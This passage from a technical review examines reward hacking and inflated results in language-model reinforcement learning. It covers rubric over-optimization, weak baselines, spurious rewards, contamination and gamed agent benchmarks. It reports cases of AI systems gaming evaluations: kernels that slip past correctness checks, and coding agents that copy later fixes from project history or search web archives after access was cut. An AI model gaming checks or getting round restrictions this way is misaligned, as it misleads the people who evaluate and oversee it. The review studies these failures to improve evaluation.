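The panel itself makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers labeled by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point accuracy measure. The strong grader scored about as high, with 80.2 and 80.1 on the two subjects, while the weak grader scored 76.3 and 74.5. When the strong grader and the panel disagree, the panel may be wrong about as often as the grader. The evidence against the weak grader is more convincing because it also agreed less with the experts' labels.

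Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that doesn't need a panel. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, this difference reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run.

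### What the rubric leaves out

To look for omissions in the rubrics, the team had the same panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong grader, 432 of 500 prompts had a clear winner in both comparisons. The panel picked the trained model for 373 of these (86%) when it used the rubric, but picked the starting model for 355 (82%) when it didn't. The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%, which don't match these counts.

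The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics give 90.2% of their weight to what an answer should contain and 8.6% to avoiding errors or other faults. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They met more of the content criteria but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding faults. Longer answers also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. For a given question, answers that met more of the content criteria did not have a higher proportion of false claims.

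A stronger grader reduced this problem but did not remove it. In medicine, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by about one point with the strong grader. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. If these ratings are right, all four runs ended in reward hacking even in the strict sense. The team trained only one model for each combination of subject and grader, so chance may account for some of the difference between graders.

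HealthBench also did not capture most of this decline, because 76% of its weight is for content. In the medical run with the strong grader, the HealthBench score rose by almost half. But when the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions without using a rubric, it preferred the starting model in 57% of the cases with a clear winner. HealthBench is therefore a useful check on the grader, but because it also relies on rubrics, it is not an independent measure of what rubrics leave out.

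The panel's instructions probably increased the starting model's lead. The judges had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but judges with different instructions might have valued the extra detail more. No people compared the answers, so the study doesn't show how many patients or doctors would have preferred the shorter ones.

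## Re-tests of published reasoning gains

In mathematics, the reward and the benchmark usually both measure whether the model's final answer is correct. A model therefore has fewer ways to raise its reward without improving than it would if a rubric or a preference model scored its answers. Published gains can still be too large because the team measured the starting model badly, got a lucky run, or tested on questions the model had already seen.

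Researchers who train programs to play games and control simulated robots ran into the problem of luck earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) trained one algorithm ten times on the same simulated robot, changing only the random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) found that papers on Atari games often compared algorithms after only a few runs each, and that some of their conclusions changed with many more runs and proper uncertainty ranges.

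### Thirty questions and twenty seeds

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in language models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They first measured how much the same model's score varies between runs, testing nine open models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with 20 seeds each on three benchmarks. These were MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, and two much smaller sets from American mathematics competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

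AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. The paper calls this a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but that figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. On a 30-question test, chance gives a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, and the highest standard deviation the paper reports for AIME 2024 is 8.9. Even with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best and worst of 20 runs would differ by about 15 points on average.

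AIME scores also varied with the hardware, by up to 8 points for one small model and up to 6 for a larger one across five computing clusters. Although these scores were averaged over several seeds, chance alone could produce a spread of about 4 points, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference. Changing the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Models also did worse when a length limit cut off their answers.

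### Which gains survived

The team then tested published models on the same type of rented graphics processor and with the same harness, using the best temperature for each model. They averaged results over ten seeds on AIME and AMC and over three on larger benchmarks. The table shows some of the results as the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
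|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (start)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B (start)** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
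| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |

The models in the first group started from one that had already learned to reason by imitating a much larger model. The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant gain for any of the three Open-RS versions. They call DeepScaleR the only clear and consistent improvement in this group.

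That verdict may be too harsh on some of the others. The paper's opening chart compares the gains with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2.3, so it would pass an ordinary significance test. But with so many models and benchmarks, a few such results could occur by chance, and STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025.

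Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from the base models in Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These base models had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Gains on MATH-500 were typically 12 to 19 points, but the trained models often did no better than Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception. The paper says it beat the instruction-tuned version on every benchmark, but it scored lower on one of the six, Minerva (31.6% against 34.9%).

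Hochlehnert and colleagues also warn of overfitting, because some gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. LIMR gained 10.0 points on the older test and lost 0.9 on the newer one. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero kept nearly all of their gains, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Models trained to imitate detailed solutions from stronger models did well on both tests, but because they had that help, the comparison doesn't show that imitation is the better training method.

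The paper recommends a standard for future evaluations:

- run at least ten seeds on small benchmarks, and report the mean and standard deviation;
- tune the temperature and similar settings for each model, then keep them fixed across tasks;
- allow long enough answers and use the prompt format that each model expects;
- extract answers with software that recognizes equivalent expressions;
- publish the code, prompts and outputs, with the software packaged so that others can run it under the same conditions.

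This standard measures only the noise in testing. The comparison included one trained model per size for each published method, so another training run of the same method might have ranked differently.

### Starting scores that were too low

In their May 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with Qwen's official score or the one from *A Sober Look*. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below these. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model. They suggest the low starting scores had causes such as unsuitable temperatures, short answer limits, and software that missed correct answers in an unexpected format.

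Two of the seven papers illustrate the effect on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including a random one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The last row subtracts the starting score that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

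| | Correct reward | Random reward | One training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score in the paper | 49.4 | 49.4 | 36.0 |
| Starting score in *A Sober Look* | 64.3 | 64.3 | 51.7 |
| Score after training | 78.5 | 70.8 | 73.6 |
| Gain in the paper | 29.1 | 21.4 | 37.6 |
| Gain over the higher starting score | 14.2 | 6.5 | 21.9 |

The higher starting score removes about half of the gain from correct rewards and more than two thirds of the gain from random ones.

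This subtraction combines scores from different harnesses. If a better harness also added 15 points to the trained models' scores, the original gains would be right. That is unlikely, because the 7-billion-parameter model trained on correct rewards would then score 93%, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9% in *A Sober Look*. *A Sober Look* also tested three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using one harness throughout, and found gains of 12 to 15 points. The corrected figure of 14.2 falls within that range.

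Another objection is that Qwen's official scores came from prompts with worked examples, while many of the papers gave their models only the question. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. The objection matters most where the trained model seems to lose. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' secondhand summary of the essay, reports one such case, a method that rewards a model for its own certainty. The trained model failed to beat an official score obtained with examples in the prompt, while the paper's own baseline had none. The two comparisons in the table avoid this problem because *A Sober Look* put no examples in its prompts either.

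The criticized teams have discussed these issues themselves. Wang and colleagues used Qwen's official evaluation software, so their low baseline didn't come from an improvised test. They acknowledge that much of the gain from some training examples and from full training sets may come from fixing the format of the answers.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that the results of *Spurious Rewards* held with several prompts. It also supports the complaint about baselines, because it shows that the untrained model's score depended heavily on the prompt. Adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised that score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, more than any established prompt did. The resulting score, about 69%, was almost as high as the score after training on random rewards.

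### Answers in the wrong place

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a gain comes from format alone. Models trained on mathematics often learn to put their final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that many harnesses look for first. On a science question, a base model wrote that the correct answer was "B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put a B in a box. Both were right, but a harness that reads only boxes gave the base model no credit.

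Lyu took released pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning, and scored the same outputs twice, once with the answer-extraction software in public evaluation harnesses and once with a program that also accepts answers stated in the text. The tests were multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science that the models hadn't been trained on. For four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 22.5 points with the first method and 4.0 with the second, so 82% of the gain came from a change in answer format. When language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77%.

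The measured gain can depend heavily on the scoring software. On one set of 500 science questions, the gain was 30.6 points with harnesses that read only boxed answers, 9.8 with Lyu's program, and 1.0 with Qwen's software. With another program, which looks for a line that starts with "Answer:", the score fell by 1.8 points.

Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the software to benchmarks that its developers don't use it for, so the 82% isn't an estimate for published results. It also doesn't apply to mathematics, where both models in these pairs already put nearly all their answers in boxes. In a pair of models with 32 billion parameters, only about 2% of the gain came from format, so almost all of it was real.

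A baseline can also be wrong because someone tested the wrong model. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), on a multilingual model, corrects such a mistake in its own results. The team had trained from one version of the starting model but used an earlier version as the baseline. After the correction, the gain on AIME 2025 fell from 40.0 points to 1.5, while a small loss on the knowledge test MMLU became a gain of 9.5. Comparing result files didn't reveal the error because nearly all the baseline scores matched across them. The team found it from the model's recorded file path.

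### Why random rewards can raise a score

Shao and colleagues wanted to know how much information a reward needs to contain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with five rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

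The first release gave 28.8 points for correct answers, while the later versions give 29.1.

The effect was largely limited to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Even with Qwen, correct rewards were clearly better on AIME 2025, where the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several model families, since many papers had drawn their conclusions mainly from Qwen.

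A random reward contains no information about the answers, so its effect has to come from the training algorithm and the starting model. The algorithm was GRPO, which many of the image experiments also used. GRPO limits how far one round of training can change each token's probability, often to 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, rewards no longer raise it, but penalties can still lower it. Below the lower limit, the reverse holds. With random rewards, the ordinary updates cancel out, and only these corrections at the limits remain.

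The corrections at the two limits don't cancel for tokens that the model already favours. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so only the correction at the lower limit applies, and it pushes the probability up. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the corrections roughly balance. Random rewards can therefore reinforce a model's strongest habits, which is the explanation given in the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*. Lambert, one of its co-authors, says in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that an experiment without these limits fitted the explanation.

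One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing its reasoning as Python code, which it can't run. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. But the switch to code can't explain the whole gain. If the accuracy of each type of answer had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have lifted the total score from 49.4% to 57.6%, while the model trained on random rewards reached 70.8%. At least one type of answer must also have become more accurate or easier for the harness to parse.

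### Did the models remember the questions?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a different explanation for Qwen's results. They gave models the first 60% of each test question and checked how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
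| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain without contamination. The problems and their solutions had been public for years, and Qwen's developers trained it on a huge collection of web text. The effect disappeared on benchmarks released after Qwen.

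To see how training works without leaked questions, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that need five or ten steps. They used 700 for training and 300 for testing. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse.

This is good evidence that correct rewards can produce real gains, but weaker evidence that memory explains the effect of random ones, because long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways too. Wu and colleagues say that the model's typical token probability on the ten-step problems was about 0.5, where the limits in GRPO have little effect. Random rewards might therefore fail on any task where the model is unsure, whether or not it has seen the questions. A better test would use new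 problems that the model already solves confidently.

Part of the apparent gain also came from a weak baseline. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat format than without it. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the models back to the scores they could already reach without the format.

The contamination may also include close variants of the test questions. Lambert suspects this of Qwen's training data because the model kept its accuracy when researchers changed the numbers in benchmark problems. A model trained on such variants has learned more than a list of answers, but its score would still overstate how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

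Researchers still disagree about when and why random rewards help. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) uses the activity inside Qwen's layers to argue that random rewards activate stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) argues that random rewards can help even without contamination. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues find that the effect depends on the algorithm, starting model and prompt format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, considers the question open because the experiments differ in all these respects.

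*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides evidence that the effect is not limited to Qwen. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained only an instruction to solve a math problem, followed by random tokens. The model's accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. A team that first measured this model at 20.5% could have credited almost any reward with a large improvement.

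Contamination doesn't account for all the gains from correct rewards either. Given the first 60% of each of the 272 questions in the Minerva benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one. Yet *A Sober Look* reports that training raised its Minerva score from 17.3% to between 30.1% and 34.9%. Better formatting may account for some of this gain, but memorized questions are unlikely to explain it.

A benchmark's test questions can also be too familiar to a model without having leaked. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's official training questions gave nearly the same score as training on its test questions. The two sets may be so similar that a high score is weak evidence of how a model will do on harder or differently worded problems, and the trained models did struggle with those.

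### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team gives each of two methods n runs, and the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true gain Δ has to equal 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Solving for n gives

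n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ².

If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a team needs 99 runs per method to detect a gain of 2 points, 44 to detect a gain of 3, and 16 to detect a gain of 5. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed.

With one run per method, the difference would have to reach 13.9 points to be significant. A method with a true gain of 2 points would pass the test only in a very lucky run, and the paper would then report about seven times the real gain. Picking the best run also inflates the reported result. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the highest of five scores averages 5.8 points above the mean.

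Most teams can't do 99 training runs, but they can reduce the noise in testing with little extra compute. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point from training and 5 points from a single test, detecting a 2-point gain takes 103 training runs per method when each trained model is tested once. Testing each model 16 times and averaging the scores reduces this to 11. Larger benchmarks also reduce test noise, but neither approach removes the variation between training runs.

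Recent papers suggest that 5 points is too high for many benchmarks. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three training runs on coding problems had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points or less with a 32-billion-parameter model, and between 0.7 and 1.0 with a 7-billion-parameter one. With a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives four runs per method for a 2-point gain, but the true number is about six because the formula gives too low a number for such small samples. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If that estimate is 1, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.

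Training noise can exceed the uncertainty that papers usually report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) kept the data, settings and test fixed and changed only the training seed. The variation between runs was about twice the ordinary error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. The paper says its own earlier comparisons drew finer distinctions than its measurements could support.

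### Gains that held up

Several 2026 papers repeated their training and found effects too large to be chance. *MLToolBench* (2026), on agents that develop machine-learning software, compared a new training method with one that rewards only the final outcome. Over three training runs, the outcome-only method succeeded on 47.9% of tasks similar to its training tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The new method averaged 20.8 points higher. On less similar tasks, the lead shrank to 5.0 points, but every run of the new method still scored higher than all three runs of the outcome-only method. All runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so they don't show how much results would vary if the earlier training stage were also repeated.

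Training each model several times with different random seeds can also show which leads over rival methods are real. *SD-Search* (2026) trained three search agents with five seeds each. The new method averaged 42.8%, clearly above one rival's 40.4% but level with another's 42.9%, and the paper claims only to match the second. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained a model to decide when to join a conversation. The model scored 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1 before reinforcement learning, 0.520 after training on one reward, and 0.549 after training on another. These differences were no larger than those between seeds, so the paper concluded that neither reward had helped.

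*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that repeated tests of the same models on AIME differed by about 2 to 3 points. Its figures imply that reinforcement learning added about 11 points on the 2024 questions and 12 on the 2025 ones. Replacing about 4.5% of the starting model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote its answers recovered around 90% of the gain. Training had therefore changed a small number of important decisions, and the gain is hard to attribute to lucky test runs.

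Researchers also disagree about whether training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Some earlier work had found that starting models solve more problems than trained ones when both get hundreds of attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training, with 256 attempts at each. Some problems that the starting model had never solved became solvable, while others that it had solved were lost, so the total number solved did not show the gains. After training only on problems it had failed in all of eight attempts, the model solved more problems in total on difficult benchmarks than the starting model did. This comparison gives both models the same number of attempts, as the matched-budget protocol for verifiable rewards requires.

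## Cases and audits of gamed benchmarks

An agent has more ways to raise its score than a model that only writes a final answer, because it can run programs, read files and often search the web. People have usually caught gamed agent benchmarks by running the published code themselves or by reading transcripts.

Either the model or the person submitting it can game a benchmark. The model may take a shortcut during a test, such as looking up a published solution. Submitters can also tamper with the result by giving the agent the answers beforehand or entering a special version of the model. A better-protected harness stops many shortcuts by models, but preventing tampering calls for rules on what people may submit, such as those of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench.

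When a developer optimizes a system on a benchmark, the optimization rewards any shortcut that raises the score. A model that never trained on the benchmark can still take a shortcut, and then every team that tests the model may report too high a score.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that the kernels were up to 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. The system generated kernels in small batches, tested and timed them, and used fast ones as examples for the next batch. Although Sakana didn't train a model for this, measured speed was still the reward being optimized, so a kernel that fooled the test or the timer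 was likely to be kept and used as an example.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported modest median speedups of 1.34 times over all 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark and 1.52 times over the 186 on which the system at least matched PyTorch. The project page also advertised speedups of 381 and 147 times on two operations. These headline figures came from the highest scores, where errors in a reward do the most damage.

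After Sakana published its kernels, a Twitter user called main_horse tested some of them. The system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. According to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company had already caught a similar trick and thrown out early results from kernels that reused PyTorch's own output. Lange and colleagues say they checked their top kernels for exploits, but they missed the memory exploit.

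Within days, Sakana admitted the problem, said the system could also exploit flaws in the tasks, apologized to readers and promised a revised paper. Sakana wrote in its statement that kernels had avoided the check "in a number of cases", but in the amended paper it wrote "in a small percentage of cases". According to Techmeme, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the gains were closer to 10% to 100% in preliminary results (1.1 to 2 times the original speed).

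The revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tests a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times on all 200, but only 1.49 times after the team excluded flawed tasks, of which the paper lists 88. If both figures are plain averages, the excluded tasks averaged a speedup of about 5.2 times.

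Many of these speedups, which Lange and colleagues describe as exploits, look more like the result of a weak baseline. In 74 of the 88 excluded tasks, a language model had flagged the reference code as inefficient or as containing redundant steps. For example, one kernel was 51 times faster than the reference at multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The reference code did the full multiplication, zeros included, while the kernel got the right answer with far less work by only scaling each row. The improvement was real, but a competent programmer wouldn't have written the reference code that way. Another kernel was 124 times faster on a task that always has the same correct output, so it could skip the calculation. A kernel cheats in the ordinary sense only if it passes with a wrong answer or fools the timer.

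On a stricter benchmark that the team built for the revision, the best kernels were about 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance on inputs of a different size, but a kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

### Common exploits of KernelBench

Sakana was not the only team to run into these problems. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers, lists four common exploits:

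- The model calls an existing library function instead of writing a kernel.
- The model writes a kernel but never uses it, and runs simpler or existing code instead.
- The code does nothing, and the harness reads a correct answer that the reference program left in memory.
- Part of the work happens where the timer doesn't count it.

The first two exploits can produce a correct answer at an accurately measured speed, so neither a better correctness test nor a better timer would catch them. Someone has to check that the program contains what the task asked for. *CudaForge* (2025) reports such behaviour in CUDA-L1, a rival system trained by reinforcement learning, which often returned PyTorch's official code instead of optimizing a kernel.

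For the other two, the lab recommends comparing the measured time with what the hardware can do. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Any shorter time must come from an error or an exploit. Because a longer time doesn't rule out an exploit, the lab also advises inspecting every high-scoring output, since new exploits kept appearing after it had fixed the known ones.

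The lab also corrected problems unrelated to cheating. Dozens of tasks had finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide the difference between good and bad code. The new versions of the easier tasks take 1 to 15 milliseconds.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measures the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Agents based on three leading models repeatedly improved a program using public tests, and the researchers scored the results on tests the agents couldn't see. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the public score without improving the hidden one. The share was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which has harder algorithm problems. The share also grew with the amount of optimization, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, which fits the theory of over-optimization.

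The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but the term is too broad. A kernel overfitted to one input size can be faster on the public tests and no faster on the hidden ones without exploiting any flaw, as Sakana's results with other input sizes show. Timing noise could also make an unchanged program appear faster. The hidden tests expose exploited flaws, overfitting and timing noise, but don't distinguish between them.

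The researchers also had agents review their own work at random moments or after a sudden jump in the score. In some settings, this cut the KernelBench share by 17 to 19 points, but it did not consistently help on ALE-Bench and sometimes made matters worse there.

### Poolside's weekend jump

Poolside, which develops coding models, caught an inflated score in its own training. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a reinforcement learning run for the company's model Laguna M.1. Over one weekend, its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose "20%" to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The starting score was about 44% if the increase is in percentage points, or about 53% if it is relative.

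In SWE-Bench Pro, agents must resolve real software issues that developers have already fixed. Each task's files contained the project's full history, including changes made after the agent's intended starting point. The agent searched this history and copied the later fix. The team became suspicious because the score had jumped on this benchmark but not on others, and they found the copying in the transcripts.

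After the team removed the later history, the agent looked for the projects on GitHub, and then in web archives and software registries. Blocking GitHub was difficult because the harness relied on it to install software. The team also told the agent not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history. In early tests, this reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

Poolside reported the flaw publicly and worked with Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, to correct it. Other users had reported it the year before. Adams and colleagues don't give a corrected score, so it is unclear how much of the jump came from copied fixes. They also don't say that the run trained on SWE-Bench Pro's own tasks. The sudden rise during reinforcement learning suggests that training had rewarded copying elsewhere, but one run can't establish this.

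Some cases were harder to judge. On a Terminal-Bench task about computer graphics, the agent found a well-known program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration. Programmers routinely do this, and Adams and colleagues decline to call it cheating. Banning all web access would prevent such legitimate research and make tasks that require a download impossible.

### Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

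In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chat models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The score put Maverick in second place. But Meta had entered an experimental version optimized for conversation, which was different from the model people could download.

Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, though not prominently. Outside researchers noticed the label, and users saw that this version gave longer, chattier answers with many emojis. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score and added the downloadable model to its ranking, where it came in 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and it changed its own rules. Meta replied that it regularly experiments with custom variants, and it denied a separate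 rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets.

The submitter's choice of model was misleading in this case, because readers could easily take the experimental model's score to describe the model they were downloading. The experimental model took no shortcut during the test. It answered users' questions, and people did prefer its answers.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena allowed some developers to test many variants and publish only the score they liked best. Arena replied that developers could decide how many variants to submit, and that it wasn't unfair if some submitted more than others. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and submits models to Arena.

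Choosing the best of many variants inflates a score just as reporting the best of several runs does. If 27 equally good variants have scores with a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 20 points better than it is. On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. New votes collected after the choice would remove this inflation, but not the advantage a model gains by learning a style that voters like. That advantage probably mattered more for Maverick, given its fall from second place to 32nd.

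To test whether access to Arena's data helps, Singh, Nan and colleagues also trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena conversations. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard takes its prompts from Arena, so the result doesn't show a similar gain on other tasks.

Choosing a model variant by its Arena votes and then reporting its Arena score is a form of metric interference, even though people cast the votes.

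### Cursor's audit of copied fixes

Audits can estimate how common shortcuts are, which individual cases don't show. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. An AI agent read 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, without knowing whether each attempt had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all transcripts, the model had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had searched the project's history.

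Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except for software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The score dropped much less than the share of copied fixes might lead one to expect. If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the tasks where it copied a fix, its score would have fallen to about 32%, but it seems to have been able to solve roughly three quarters of them by itself. A copied solution therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability to solve the task, and the 63% figure measures how often the model copied fixes, not how much copying inflated its score.

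The 14-point drop is only an estimate of the inflation. The restricted harness also blocks documentation that a programmer could legitimately read, which makes the drop too large. But the fixes are public, so a model may remember some from its training data, and the restricted score would then still be too high.

Access also changed the ranking of models. The table shows some results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark, with each model at its highest listed setting.

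| Model | Score with open access (%) | Score with restricted access (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Composer 2.5 fell from third place to last. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions depended on access to the history and the web. Jain concludes that newer models exploit benchmarks far more often, though the GPT models don't show the same trend.

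Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it competes with the companies whose models it tested, and Jain recommends CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark of private code, as a better alternative. However, Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says that Cursor doesn't treat the standard score as reliable for Composer. The audit also used older versions of some task files, from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history, so current versions might show smaller drops. Attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping, so the results also depend on the prompt.

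### Why two security audits found 37.1% and 0.3%

Two audits of the security benchmark Cybench reached very different figures. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, in which players break into a system or analyse files to find a secret string called a flag. Many past competitors have published solutions.

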